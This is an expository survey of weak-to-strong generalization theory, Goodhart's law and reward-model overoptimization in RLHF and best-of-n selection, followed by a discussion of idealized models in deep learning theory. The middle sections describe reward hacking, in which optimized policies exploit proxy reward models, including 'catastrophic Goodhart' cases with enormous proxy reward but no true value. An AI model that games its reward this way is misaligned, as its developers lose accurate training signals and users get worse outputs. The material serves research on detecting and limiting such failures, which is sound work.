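Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, show how large the student's improvement over its supervisor can be. Their inputs are Gaussian, with many more features than examples, and the correct label is the sign of the input's component along one hidden direction. The supervisor learns from n correctly labeled examples and labels a much larger set for the student. Each model uses the shortest weight vector that fits all its labels exactly. The student's features include all of the supervisor's, so it could imitate the supervisor perfectly.

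As n grows, the supervisor's accuracy can approach 50% while the student's approaches 100%. This is possible because the student's features have much more variance along the correct direction than along most of the directions in which the supervisor errs. For example, suppose the supervisor's weight vector has length 1 in standardized coordinates, with a component of 0.1 along the correct direction and the rest spread over thousands of others. The supervisor is then 53.2% accurate. If the student keeps 10% of the weight along the correct direction and 0.1% of the weight along each of the others, its accuracy is 96.8%, leaving aside the noise from its own limited data. If it kept the same share of every weight, its accuracy would also be 53.2%.

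With too few weak labels, the student does no better than guessing. With enough of them, it can succeed even where training it on n correct labels would have failed. But Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate the supervisor once there are many more weak labels than features. They also expect it to do so with fewer labels than features if the supervisor's errors lie along a direction that has moderately high variance in the student's features.

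The jump from chance to perfect accuracy also depends on the idealized assumption that the correct direction is exactly one of the principal directions of the student's features. Wu and Sahai argue that this rarely holds in real tasks, so accuracy would instead move between intermediate levels. Even in their simulations, with n = 50, the student improved gradually.

### How far can a student surpass its supervisor?

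Other theorists use random-feature networks, in which only the last layer learns and a wider network is stronger. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) give the supervisor unlimited correct data, so its errors come only from its limited width. The student is infinitely wide and learns from the supervisor's predictions. If the correct function has variance 1 and the supervisor's squared error is f, the student's error is at least f². The student's error could therefore be as low as 0.01 if the supervisor's is 0.1, but no lower than 0.81 if the supervisor's is 0.9. Medvedev and colleagues had proved a similar limit in 2025.

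The square arises for the same reason as the fall from 0.4 to 0.16 in the Gaussian example. In the simplest case, the supervisor shrinks the correct function to a fraction 1 − f of its size, which causes an error of f². It also adds unrelated patterns with variance f(1 − f), and the two errors sum to f. The student can filter out the unrelated patterns but cannot detect the shrinkage, so an error of f² remains.

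The student has to stop training at the right time to filter out the unrelated patterns. It learns the high-variance directions first, so it can learn the correct function before most of these patterns. If it trains long enough, its error rises back to f. For ReLU networks and a function of a single degree of complexity, Oliveira and Paquette show that a well-chosen stopping time brings the student within a constant factor of the limit. This result assumes Gaussian universality, which they support with simulations. If the function combines simple and complex parts, each part may need a different stopping time, and the improvement can be smaller.

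Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, ask whether the student's error also falls faster as data grows. If the supervisor's width and ridge penalty are optimal for its data, the student cannot improve the scaling exponent. If noise in the supervisor's training data causes most of its error, a student with a suitable width and penalty can always improve it. The student may reach the best possible exponent even when the supervisor's error does not fall with more data. In these cases, the student is correcting for a badly tuned supervisor.

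These gains require choosing the student's penalty or stopping time well, which is hard without correct labels. Burns and colleagues found that on the language benchmarks, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping when the student agreed best with the weak labels. But finding that point required correct labels, which a supervisor of a more capable system would not have.

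### Students that learn features

In all these models, the student's features are fixed. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that learns its own features. The student is a small convolutional network with ReLU units, and the supervisor is a linear model. Each input contains patches with easy signals, hard signals or both, plus a patch of Gaussian noise. A hard signal can appear with either sign, so a linear model does no better than chance on inputs with no easy signal.

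The student can learn the hard signals from inputs that contain both easy and hard signals, because the supervisor uses the easy signal to label these inputs correctly. For example, if 20% of inputs have only hard signals, the supervisor is wrong on at least 10% of all inputs, but the student's error can approach zero. The proof requires that inputs with both signals be much more common than inputs with only hard ones.

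When data is scarce, the student eventually fits all the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, and the amount of data determines whether this harms its accuracy on new inputs. When data is abundant, the student's test error falls to nearly zero early in training, but in simulations it rose back almost to the supervisor's level when training continued until the student fitted every label. Early stopping therefore matters even when the student learns its own features.

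Whether a student surpasses its supervisor can also depend on pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues study a nonlinear model with Gaussian inputs that have extra variance along one direction in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). A student that starts from random weights does worse than its supervisor, even when it trains on correct labels. If pretraining has brought its weights close enough to the correct direction, the student can surpass the supervisor, but it stops improving at a level set by the supervisor's bias. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of partly pretrained copies of the Pythia and OLMo language models, which began to surpass their supervisors only after a certain amount of pretraining.

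### Are human errors easy to copy?

The favourable theorems require most of the supervisor's errors to lie where the student's features are absent or weak, or where the student would learn them late. Careless human mistakes may meet this condition, but shared biases may not. Suppose people mislabel 20% of answers, 15% through random slips and 5% because they consistently prefer a certain style. With enough labels, a capable student can average out the slips, but it will learn the style preference, and more labels from the same people will only make it reproduce that preference more exactly.

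Burns and colleagues tested this in a linear setting close to the theory. They took a language model's features for a set of science questions and gave the supervisor only the first k features and the student all of them. The student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly and was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead put the same number of errors in the labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

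The type of error also mattered when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models. In one test, the wrong labels followed a simple spurious pattern: they were all on the longest questions. Students learned these errors much faster than those of a real weak model. In another test, every question included a sentence stating the supervisor's answer, so the student only had to repeat it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term. This is a worst case, because no real supervisor would be this easy to copy.

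In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. More capable systems may not resist human errors in the same way. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had not been pretrained to predict weak models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Such a model resembles the student that covers all three directions in the linear example.

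They also worry that their results are too optimistic, because the pretraining data probably contained people's answers to similar questions, while human examples of superhuman work may not exist. To check this, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a linear layer on top of image models pretrained without classification labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate on ImageNet. The larger student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for a similar model trained on correct labels. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without pretraining on labelled examples, although a supervisor's errors on ImageNet may be easier to average out than human biases.

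A student that gives biased answers may still represent the correct ones internally. On some of the language benchmarks, a linear classifier trained on correct labels was 72% accurate using the original student's features and 78% accurate using the student's features after fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole student on correct labels gave 82%. A small set of reliable labels, if someone can produce it, might therefore recover much of what weak supervision misses.

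### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

In the 2023 experiments, the supervisor learned from correct labels on the same kind of data that it later labelled. People supervising a more capable system may have to judge unfamiliar cases, like a radiologist reading scans from a new machine. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested this by training a supervisor on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then having it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

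The linear account suggests a possible reason. A corruption that affects all the images in a similar way can cause consistent errors, which the student can learn along with the correct patterns. Jeon and colleagues did not separate consistent errors from random ones, so this explanation remains untested.

Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one while the student trains. The student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree. Under distribution shift, RAVEN outperformed the best alternative by 55% on image classification, 57% on text classification and 33% on learning preferences. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even without correct labels. But the method relies on supervisors making different errors. If they all share a bias, they will agree on the wrong answers, and the student will learn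 the bias from the start.

Even a fairly accurate student may be unsafe as a source of rewards for training another model, because optimization can push that model toward the cases the student gets wrong. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately their students predicted preferences, and left for future work whether those predictions would stay accurate under optimization.

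## Does optimizing an imperfect measure of value destroy value?

Developers often train AI systems to maximize a proxy reward, a score that only approximates what they want, such as a model's prediction of which answer people would prefer. The proxy's errors can come from limited data, human biases or a weak supervisor. Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the simplest Gaussian model, optimizing the proxy always helps, but small changes to that model reverse the result.

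### Gaussian error

Suppose a response has true value V and proxy reward U = V + X, where X is the error. Let V and X be independent standard Gaussians. Then (V − X)/2 has zero covariance with V + X, because V and X have the same variance. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so (V − X)/2 averages 0 whatever the value of U. Since V = U/2 + (V − X)/2,

E[V | U = u] = u/2.

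When true value V and error X have equal variance, a high proxy reward u is on average half true value and half error. Best-of-n selection optimizes the proxy by generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 10, the chosen response has an average proxy reward of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. With n = 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. If V and X have different variances, the expected true value changes from u/2 to u·Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), so a noisier proxy makes true value rise more slowly with proxy reward but never makes it fall.

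### Errors with heavier tails

The next table compares Gaussian error with two other error distributions that also have mean 0 and variance 1. Laplace error has density proportional to exp(−√2|x|). The heavy-tailed error has density 2/(π(1 + x²)²), which falls only as 1/x⁴. V is still a standard Gaussian, independent of the error.

| Proxy reward u | Average V, Gaussian error | Average V, Laplace error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
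|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 1.41 | 0.04 |

A standard Gaussian exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws, while the heavy-tailed error exceeds 10 about once in 5,000. If a response has U = 10, its high score therefore almost certainly comes from the error X, and its true value is close to the overall average of 0. With Laplace error, an intermediate case, each extra unit of error lowers the probability by the same factor however large the error already is, so beyond a certain point a higher score reflects only more error.

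All three versions have the same means and covariances, so they have the same Gaussian surrogate, which gives the right answer only when the error is Gaussian. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the tail of the error is critical. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal and "strong" when it is harmful.

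### What a KL penalty can guarantee

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then trains to earn high predicted reward. Developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the language model close to the original. Training then maximizes

E[U] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where π and π₀ are the new and original distributions over responses. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses from the new model. It is large when the new model often produces responses that the original would almost never produce.

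The best policy (distribution over responses) multiplies each response's original probability by e^(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If V and X are independent, this factor splits into e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). When both are standard Gaussians, the average true value rises to 1/β, so a weaker penalty (smaller β) always produces more value. The KL divergence rises to 1/β², so the average true value equals √KL.

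*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states this more generally. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. Laplace error is an exception, although it counts as light-tailed under the paper's definition. In the example above, the average of e^(X/β) becomes infinite once β falls to 0.71, and true value cannot exceed 1.41.

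For heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To see why, let q(t) be the original probability of a reward above t, and raise it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward and costs about

(c/t) log((c/t)/q(t)).

Suppose q(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it is 0.0003, and the policy behaves like the original model 99.999% of the time. If q(t) were e^(−t), the KL divergence would stay near 10 however large t was. When true value is light-tailed, a KL divergence as small as 0.0003 can hardly change its average. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of enormous proxy reward and no more true value than the original model "catastrophic Goodhart".

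The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would rule them out, but can create a new error if true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system that would then treat large and huge losses alike.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the mechanism by making a reward heavy-tailed. They raised the size of each proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, kept its sign, and trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the result. They measured true reward with a stronger reward model. True reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off under a Rényi penalty, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more severely. However,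 the Rényi penalty they used is never smaller than the KL penalty for the same β, so it may have helped partly because it was stronger.

The transformation preserves the order of the responses, so best-of-n selection would choose the same responses with or without it. Heavy tails in the score itself can therefore affect reinforcement learning without affecting best-of-n.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

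Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama responses looked approximately Gaussian. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were also approximately Gaussian.

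Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the experiments also included a search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one found scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for ordinary responses. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise average reward by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35. At the same KL divergence, best-of-n could choose from more than a million ordinary responses.

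These results are consistent with light tails, but they cover only two small models, and a better search might find higher rewards. They also measure the tail of U, and a light tail there suggests but does not prove that X is light-tailed. The guarantee requires the error to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to be violated in practice.

### True reward rises and then falls

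An earlier experiment had contradicted the simple Gaussian model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and optimized language models against those proxies. As optimization continued, the true reward (the large model's score) rose and then fell, a pattern they call "overoptimization".

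With d = √KL, their results for best-of-n followed

true reward = d(α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants and this β is unrelated to the penalty. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. True reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level when d is twice as large. The independent Gaussian model explains the rising term αd but has no falling term. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets.

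Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak true reward. A KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given KL divergence, so it acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

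Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that error depends on true value, but they cannot rule out that the reward models in this experiment had heavy-tailed errors.

A Gaussian model is better at predicting the height of the peak. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat responses as independent Gaussian draws and ask how much M pairwise comparisons help in choosing among them. The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m Gaussian draws is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average, so the gain should grow roughly as √(log M).

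The experiments used proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak true reward. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse, but log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Because the experiments used the best n for each proxy, the result does not explain why true reward falls beyond the peak.

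### A fall with Gaussian tails

Optimization can be harmful even without heavy tails if error and value are dependent. Suppose V and X are jointly Gaussian, with standard deviations 1 and 2 and correlation −0.75. Then U = V + X has variance 2 and its covariance with V is −0.5, so E[V | U = u] = −u/4. Selecting for higher U therefore lowers expected true value from the start. But E[V | U = u] is always linear in u when V and X are jointly Gaussian, so this model cannot produce a rise in value followed by a fall.

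Optimizing an imperfect measure can destroy value in a mixture of two Gaussians. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives correct and wrong answers separate Gaussian score distributions. Suppose half of all answers are correct. Correct answers have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The table's last column shows how many answers it takes, on average, to get one with at least the given score.

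| Score | Share correct at this score | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 3 |
| 4 | 88% | 75 |
| 5 | 81% | 1,100 |
| 6 | 60% | 32,000 |
| 7 | 23% | 1.1 million |
| 8 | 3% | 41 million |

Correct answers score higher on average, so mild selection helps. Wrong answers have more variable scores, so they eventually dominate the extremes. Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest wrong scores catch up with the highest correct ones when n is about

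exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Here this gives about 3,000. It is only a rough guide to when to stop, because accuracy has already started to fall by then.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for true values within a fixed range. If the proxy's error is Gaussian but its spread depends on the true value, extreme selection leads to the true value at which the error spread is largest. If low-value responses have the most variable errors, selecting by the proxy can be worse than choosing at random. This happened in the paper's simulations, including one case in which the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

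Kwa and colleagues give a related example in which V is a standard Gaussian. The error has standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Under extreme selection, V's average tends to 1, not to 0 as they say, because a higher V within that range makes an extreme score more likely. The example still supports their point, since true value stops rising even though the error averages zero at every level of V.

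Heavy-tailed error can also do more harm when it depends on the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) constructs a case in which large errors occur mostly when the true value is low, so maximizing the proxy minimizes the goal.

### How often selection goes wrong

Yano and colleagues checked their assumption on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses for each pair. Correct answers had higher reward-model scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. This pattern produces a rise and fall, though the larger variance shows what happens in the extreme tail only if the scores there are close to Gaussian.

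*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as true reward falling beyond some level of optimization while proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) observed this on mathematics and multiple-choice questions as they increased n to 1,024. They also found that reward tails ranged from light to heavy across prompts. But their rewards had a fixed maximum, and they called a tail heavy when many responses scored near that maximum, so their estimates do not test the theorem of Kwa and colleagues.

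Gui and colleagues found fewer failures in public data. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score were less often correct than average. All six involved writing code:

- With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32.
- With Starling-7B, selection did harm from the start, and accuracy fell by 16.5 points.
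- InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B also did harm from the start, with falls of 17.1 and 7.6 points.

Kwa and colleagues had found approximately Gaussian scores for a Starling model of the same size. Across all 65 combinations, the spread of the highest scores poorly predicted whether limiting n would help, scoring 0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the accuracy of top-scoring responses with the average scored 0.98, and the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking responses scored 0.97. Failures were rare, so these figures rest on few cases, but they show that the shape of the score distribution is not enough to predict whether limiting n will help.

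### Checking the highest scores

Whether optimization destroys value depends on E[V | U = u], the average true value of responses with proxy reward u, at the highest scores that optimization will reach. The tail of the error determines how this average behaves only if we also assume something about how error depends on value. One such assumption is that the two are independent, but real reward models seem to violate it. We can avoid assumptions about both the tail and the dependence by measuring the average directly, which requires someone to judge the true value of the top-scoring responses and compare it with that of typical ones.

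Such a test only shows what happens at the amount of optimization it covers. With n = 64, the chosen response comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, so a reward model can be accurate on average and still make errors on the responses that get selected. Suppose the worst flaw affects only the top one-millionth of responses. Best-of-32 selection would encounter it about 0.003% of the time, but best-of-a-million would encounter it 63% of the time, so a pool of 32 responses can't rule out a fall in value at much larger n.

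Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI system that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective causes a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. Measurements taken under weak optimization could therefore look reassuring even where strong optimization would be disastrous.

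Reinforcement learning is harder to check than best-of-n because it changes which responses the model produces. The original model might almost never generate the responses that later exploit the reward model, so evaluators have to keep judging new responses during training. Their judgements also need to be more reliable than the ones that trained the reward model, because evaluators can't detect a bias that both sets of judgements share.

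## What can a model known to be false establish?

Stylized Gaussian models are all false as descriptions of real networks, because photographs and text are not Gaussian and networks are not linear. They can still refute a general claim by providing a single counterexample. Using them to explain what happens in a real network is harder, and philosophers of science disagree about when a false model can do this.

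### Putting the missing details back

Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) distinguishes three reasons for distorting a system in a model. In Galilean idealization, scientists distort the system to make a problem solvable and hope to remove the distortions later. In minimalist idealization, they keep only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon. In multiple-models idealization, they use several incompatible models because no single model serves every purpose. Theorists often assume Gaussian data for the Galilean reason, because it makes the integrals easy. They then write as if the idealization were minimalist, although the ease of the integrals is no evidence that the omitted details make no difference.

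One way to test a result from an idealized model is to put back some of the details the model leaves out. The philosopher John Earman held that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, defend a modest version of this test. Because nobody has a complete description of the world, they ask only whether the result still holds in a somewhat more realistic model.

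In Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, an electron orbits a motionless nucleus and obeys Newton's laws. Sommerfeld added relativity in 1916. His theory predicted small splittings in hydrogen's spectral lines, and it reduced to Bohr's for electrons much slower than light. That agreement justified ignoring relativity in a first approximation, but it did not justify the orbits, which physicists abandoned in the 1920s. Sommerfeld's formula for the energy levels nevertheless matched the one Dirac derived from quantum mechanics in 1928, so even an accurate new prediction can come from a wrong mechanism.

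Neural networks suit this kind of test because researchers can change the data and the network separately. Liu acknowledges that a simple model and a real one may behave alike for different reasons, and recommends moving from one to the other by changing one feature at a time. In one project, a small network trained on two-dimensional data reproduced a behaviour of a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, but possibly by a different mechanism. Liu suggested keeping a large network and reducing CIFAR-10 to ten images, one per class. If the behaviour changes at some step, that step shows what the simple model lacks.

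### Showing that the details are irrelevant

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that a model can explain a real system without having much in common with it. In a standard example from physics, magnets, fluids and a simple grid of up and down arrows all follow the same power laws near their critical points. They explain this with a mathematical argument that the differences between these systems do not affect their large-scale behaviour. Critics reply that such an argument just identifies the features the systems share.

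On either view, someone has to show that the omitted details are irrelevant, and a resemblance between a Gaussian model's curve and a network's does not show this. Proofs of Gaussian universality do, under stated conditions, by replacing real data points with Gaussian ones.

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, distinguish models based on a well-confirmed theory from models that are not. A model of the Earth's orbit that leaves out the other planets is based on Newtonian mechanics, so physicists can add the planets and calculate how much they matter. Schelling's model of racial segregation has no such theory. Its agents live on a grid, and each one moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. Segregated neighbourhoods soon form, even though the agents would stay in mixed ones. The model ignores income and education, which may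 well affect segregation in a real city. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that some models of this kind show only how a phenomenon could arise.

Nguyen (2019) is more optimistic in *It's not a game*. If a model can be accurate without resembling its target, a very simple model can be as accurate as a complex one, though less precise and more general, provided that people interpret it properly. Schelling's model could be accurate about a general tendency but useless for predicting the pattern of segregation in Chicago. We would still need evidence from real cities to decide whether it is accurate.

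Researchers know the exact rule by which a neural network's weights change, but they have no confirmed theory of photographs or text that would tell them how to correct a Gaussian approximation of such data. A Gaussian explanation of a network's behavior therefore shows only what could be happening, unless an experiment or a universality proof supports it.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues believe a theory of deep learning is emerging, and propose to call it "learning mechanics". They point out that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training, so the obstacle is complexity. Physicists have often overcome complexity by starting with solvable cases such as the hydrogen atom. Simon and colleagues want the theory to follow from first principles, make quantitative predictions that experiments can check, and include a description of where it fails.

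Current models have limits. Linearized networks learn no features and do not capture the difficulties of optimizing a nonconvex loss. Solvable nonlinear models each describe one part of learning, and nobody has unified them.

The 2026 forum post *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes an earlier failure. Classical theorists tried to bound the gap between training error and test error by measuring how complicated a network's possible functions are. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on images with random labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, in 1.5 to 3.5 times as many steps as they needed for correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way has almost no training error but 90% test error. A bound that depends only on the architecture and training method must cover this network, so it has to allow a gap of about 90 percentage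 points, which is no useful guarantee for a network trained on correct labels.

Zhang and colleagues also found that one linear classifier of handwritten digits had larger weights than another but a lower test error. A linear model is therefore enough to show that small weights cannot explain good generalization in every case.

These results do not count against Gaussian formulas that take the labels into account. But the post's author also had doubts about learning mechanics. A commenter compared today's theory to physics before the Second World War, when physicists understood hydrogen much better than the Sun. The author replied that physicists then already knew what the Sun was made of and had a good idea of what powered it, whereas deep learning theory has only rudimentary equivalents of that knowledge. The author also complained that learning mechanics had lowered its ambitions so far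 that it was no longer interesting.

*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, by the same author, partly retracts this verdict. The author had since read that μP, the method for carrying settings from small networks to large ones, grew out of years of work by several groups, not one person's ingenuity. The author now credits that tradition with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions, but still thinks theorists are far from explaining why trained networks generalize or which features they learn, and stands by the criticism of the older bounds. The retraction relies heavily on μP, and Kosson and colleagues found that μP may work for reasons other than those given in its derivation.

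In *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, Vaintrob guesses that learning consists partly of many small linear regressions. If correct, this would be an argument that the omitted details are irrelevant. The guess assumes that a network handles features separately or in small groups, each in its own low-dimensional space, because inputs in a high-dimensional space lie too far apart to count as similar. Vaintrob is not confident in the idea and considers such models uninteresting until they make a falsifiable prediction. The one Vaintrob offers is that a collection of linear regressions at different scales should describe a network better than a single regression.

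### Choosing a model after the finding

A theorist who builds a Gaussian model after seeing an experiment can adjust the noise, the covariance and the learner until the model reproduces the effect. Very different models can also produce the same rise and fall or the same straight line, so agreement with the experiment is weak evidence for any one of them.

Bayes' rule shows how weak. Suppose a proposed mechanism has a 20% chance of being right, and that agreement is certain if it is right. How much the agreement should raise that 20% depends on how likely it was if the mechanism is wrong:

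| What agreed | Chance of agreement if the mechanism is wrong | Chance that the mechanism is right |
|---|---|---|
| An effect that the theorist chose the model to reproduce | 100% | 20% |
| The direction of a new effect, predicted in advance | 50% | 33% |
| A number predicted to within 10%, when any value in a tenfold range was plausible | 9% | 74% |

Wei and colleagues ran a test of the last kind when they predicted test error from training data alone, because the measured errors could easily have differed from the predictions. A model chosen after the finding can also gain support if someone tests consequences of the model that played no part in choosing it.

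In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt warned of a related problem they call "mathiness", mathematics that impresses readers without clarifying anything, such as a theorem that does not support a paper's main claim. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular training algorithm. The paper included a convergence theorem for convex problems, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. The proof later turned out to be wrong, yet Adam still worked well, so the theorem had added nothing to the case for using it.

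### The random-landscape model of training

Training moves a network downhill on its loss surface, which is the training loss as a function of all the weights. The network could get stuck in a poor local minimum, where the loss is high but no small change to the weights lowers it. Yet researchers had noticed that large networks trained from different starting points performed about equally well. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) tried to explain this with a random Gaussian function from physics.

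The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths that lead from an input to the output. A path contributes its input times the product of the weights along it if all its units are active, and otherwise contributes nothing. Choromanska and colleagues made these assumptions:

- The inputs to different paths are independent standard Gaussians.
- Every path has the same chance of being active, whatever the inputs.
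- The network needs only Λ distinct weights, spread evenly over its connections.
- The average squared weight is fixed.

Apart from constants, the loss of a network with H layers of weights then becomes

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_H} w_{i₁} ⋯ w_{i_H},

where the X's are independent standard Gaussians and the sum covers every combination of H weights. Physicists call this function a spherical spin glass and use it to model disordered magnets.

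A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has a million paths from input to output. The model assumes that each path has its own independent input, although the network has only 100, and it replaces the network's 20,100 weights with 100.

Mathematicians had already proved that when Λ is large, nearly all local minima of this function lie in a narrow band above the global minimum. For H = 3, the band runs from −1.657Λ to −1.633Λ, so the worst of these minima is within 1.5% of the best. Above the band, the flat points are almost all saddles with many directions leading down. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that training ends in the band and that all the minima it finds there have low test error.

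"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" tested the model on small images of handwritten digits. Test losses became more alike as networks grew from 25 to 500 hidden units, and so did the minima of simulated spin glasses as Λ grew. But the model was meant to explain this effect. The networks also had only one hidden layer, so H = 2. In that case L is a quadratic function on a sphere with only two minima, both global, and the band has no width. The experiment therefore could not test the claim about many nearly equal minima.

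Choromanska and colleagues called some of their assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and later listed removing them as an open problem. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) states that the assumptions "do not hold", but extends the same approach to residual networks. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, pointed out that the correct labels drop out of the formula for the loss L. The model therefore gives random labels the same loss surface as correct ones. Networks can fit both kinds of labels but generalize only from correct ones, so this surface cannot explain why the minima have low test error.

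The model also predicted that the global minimum becomes harder to find as networks grow. In the spin glass, gradient descent stops near the top of the band, and the gap between there and the global minimum, relative to Λ, does not shrink with size. But the large networks that Zhang and colleagues trained reached almost zero training loss, and zero is the lowest possible. The model thus reproduced the observation that inspired it but failed on one it had not been chosen to fit.

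Kawaguchi reached a stronger conclusion with fewer assumptions. In deep linear networks with squared loss, every local minimum is global under mild conditions on the data. To extend this to ReLU networks, Kawaguchi kept the assumption that paths are active at random, independently of the inputs and weights. Averaging over this randomness turns the ReLU network into a linear one.

The conclusion is false without that assumption. Pixel values are never negative, so if all the first-layer weights of a network without bias terms are negative, every hidden unit outputs zero for every image. Small changes to the weights then have no effect, and the network is stuck at a poor local minimum. Training rarely ends there in practice, but the theorem does not explain why.

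Later work tested other parts of the random-landscape model. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, removed the restriction to ReLU and still found bands of minima. This shows that the bands do not depend on ReLU, but it does not show that the independence assumptions are harmless. Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, measured the curvature of real loss surfaces and found that the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues of the curvature matrix followed the statistics of random matrices. Baskerville then built new models on this property.

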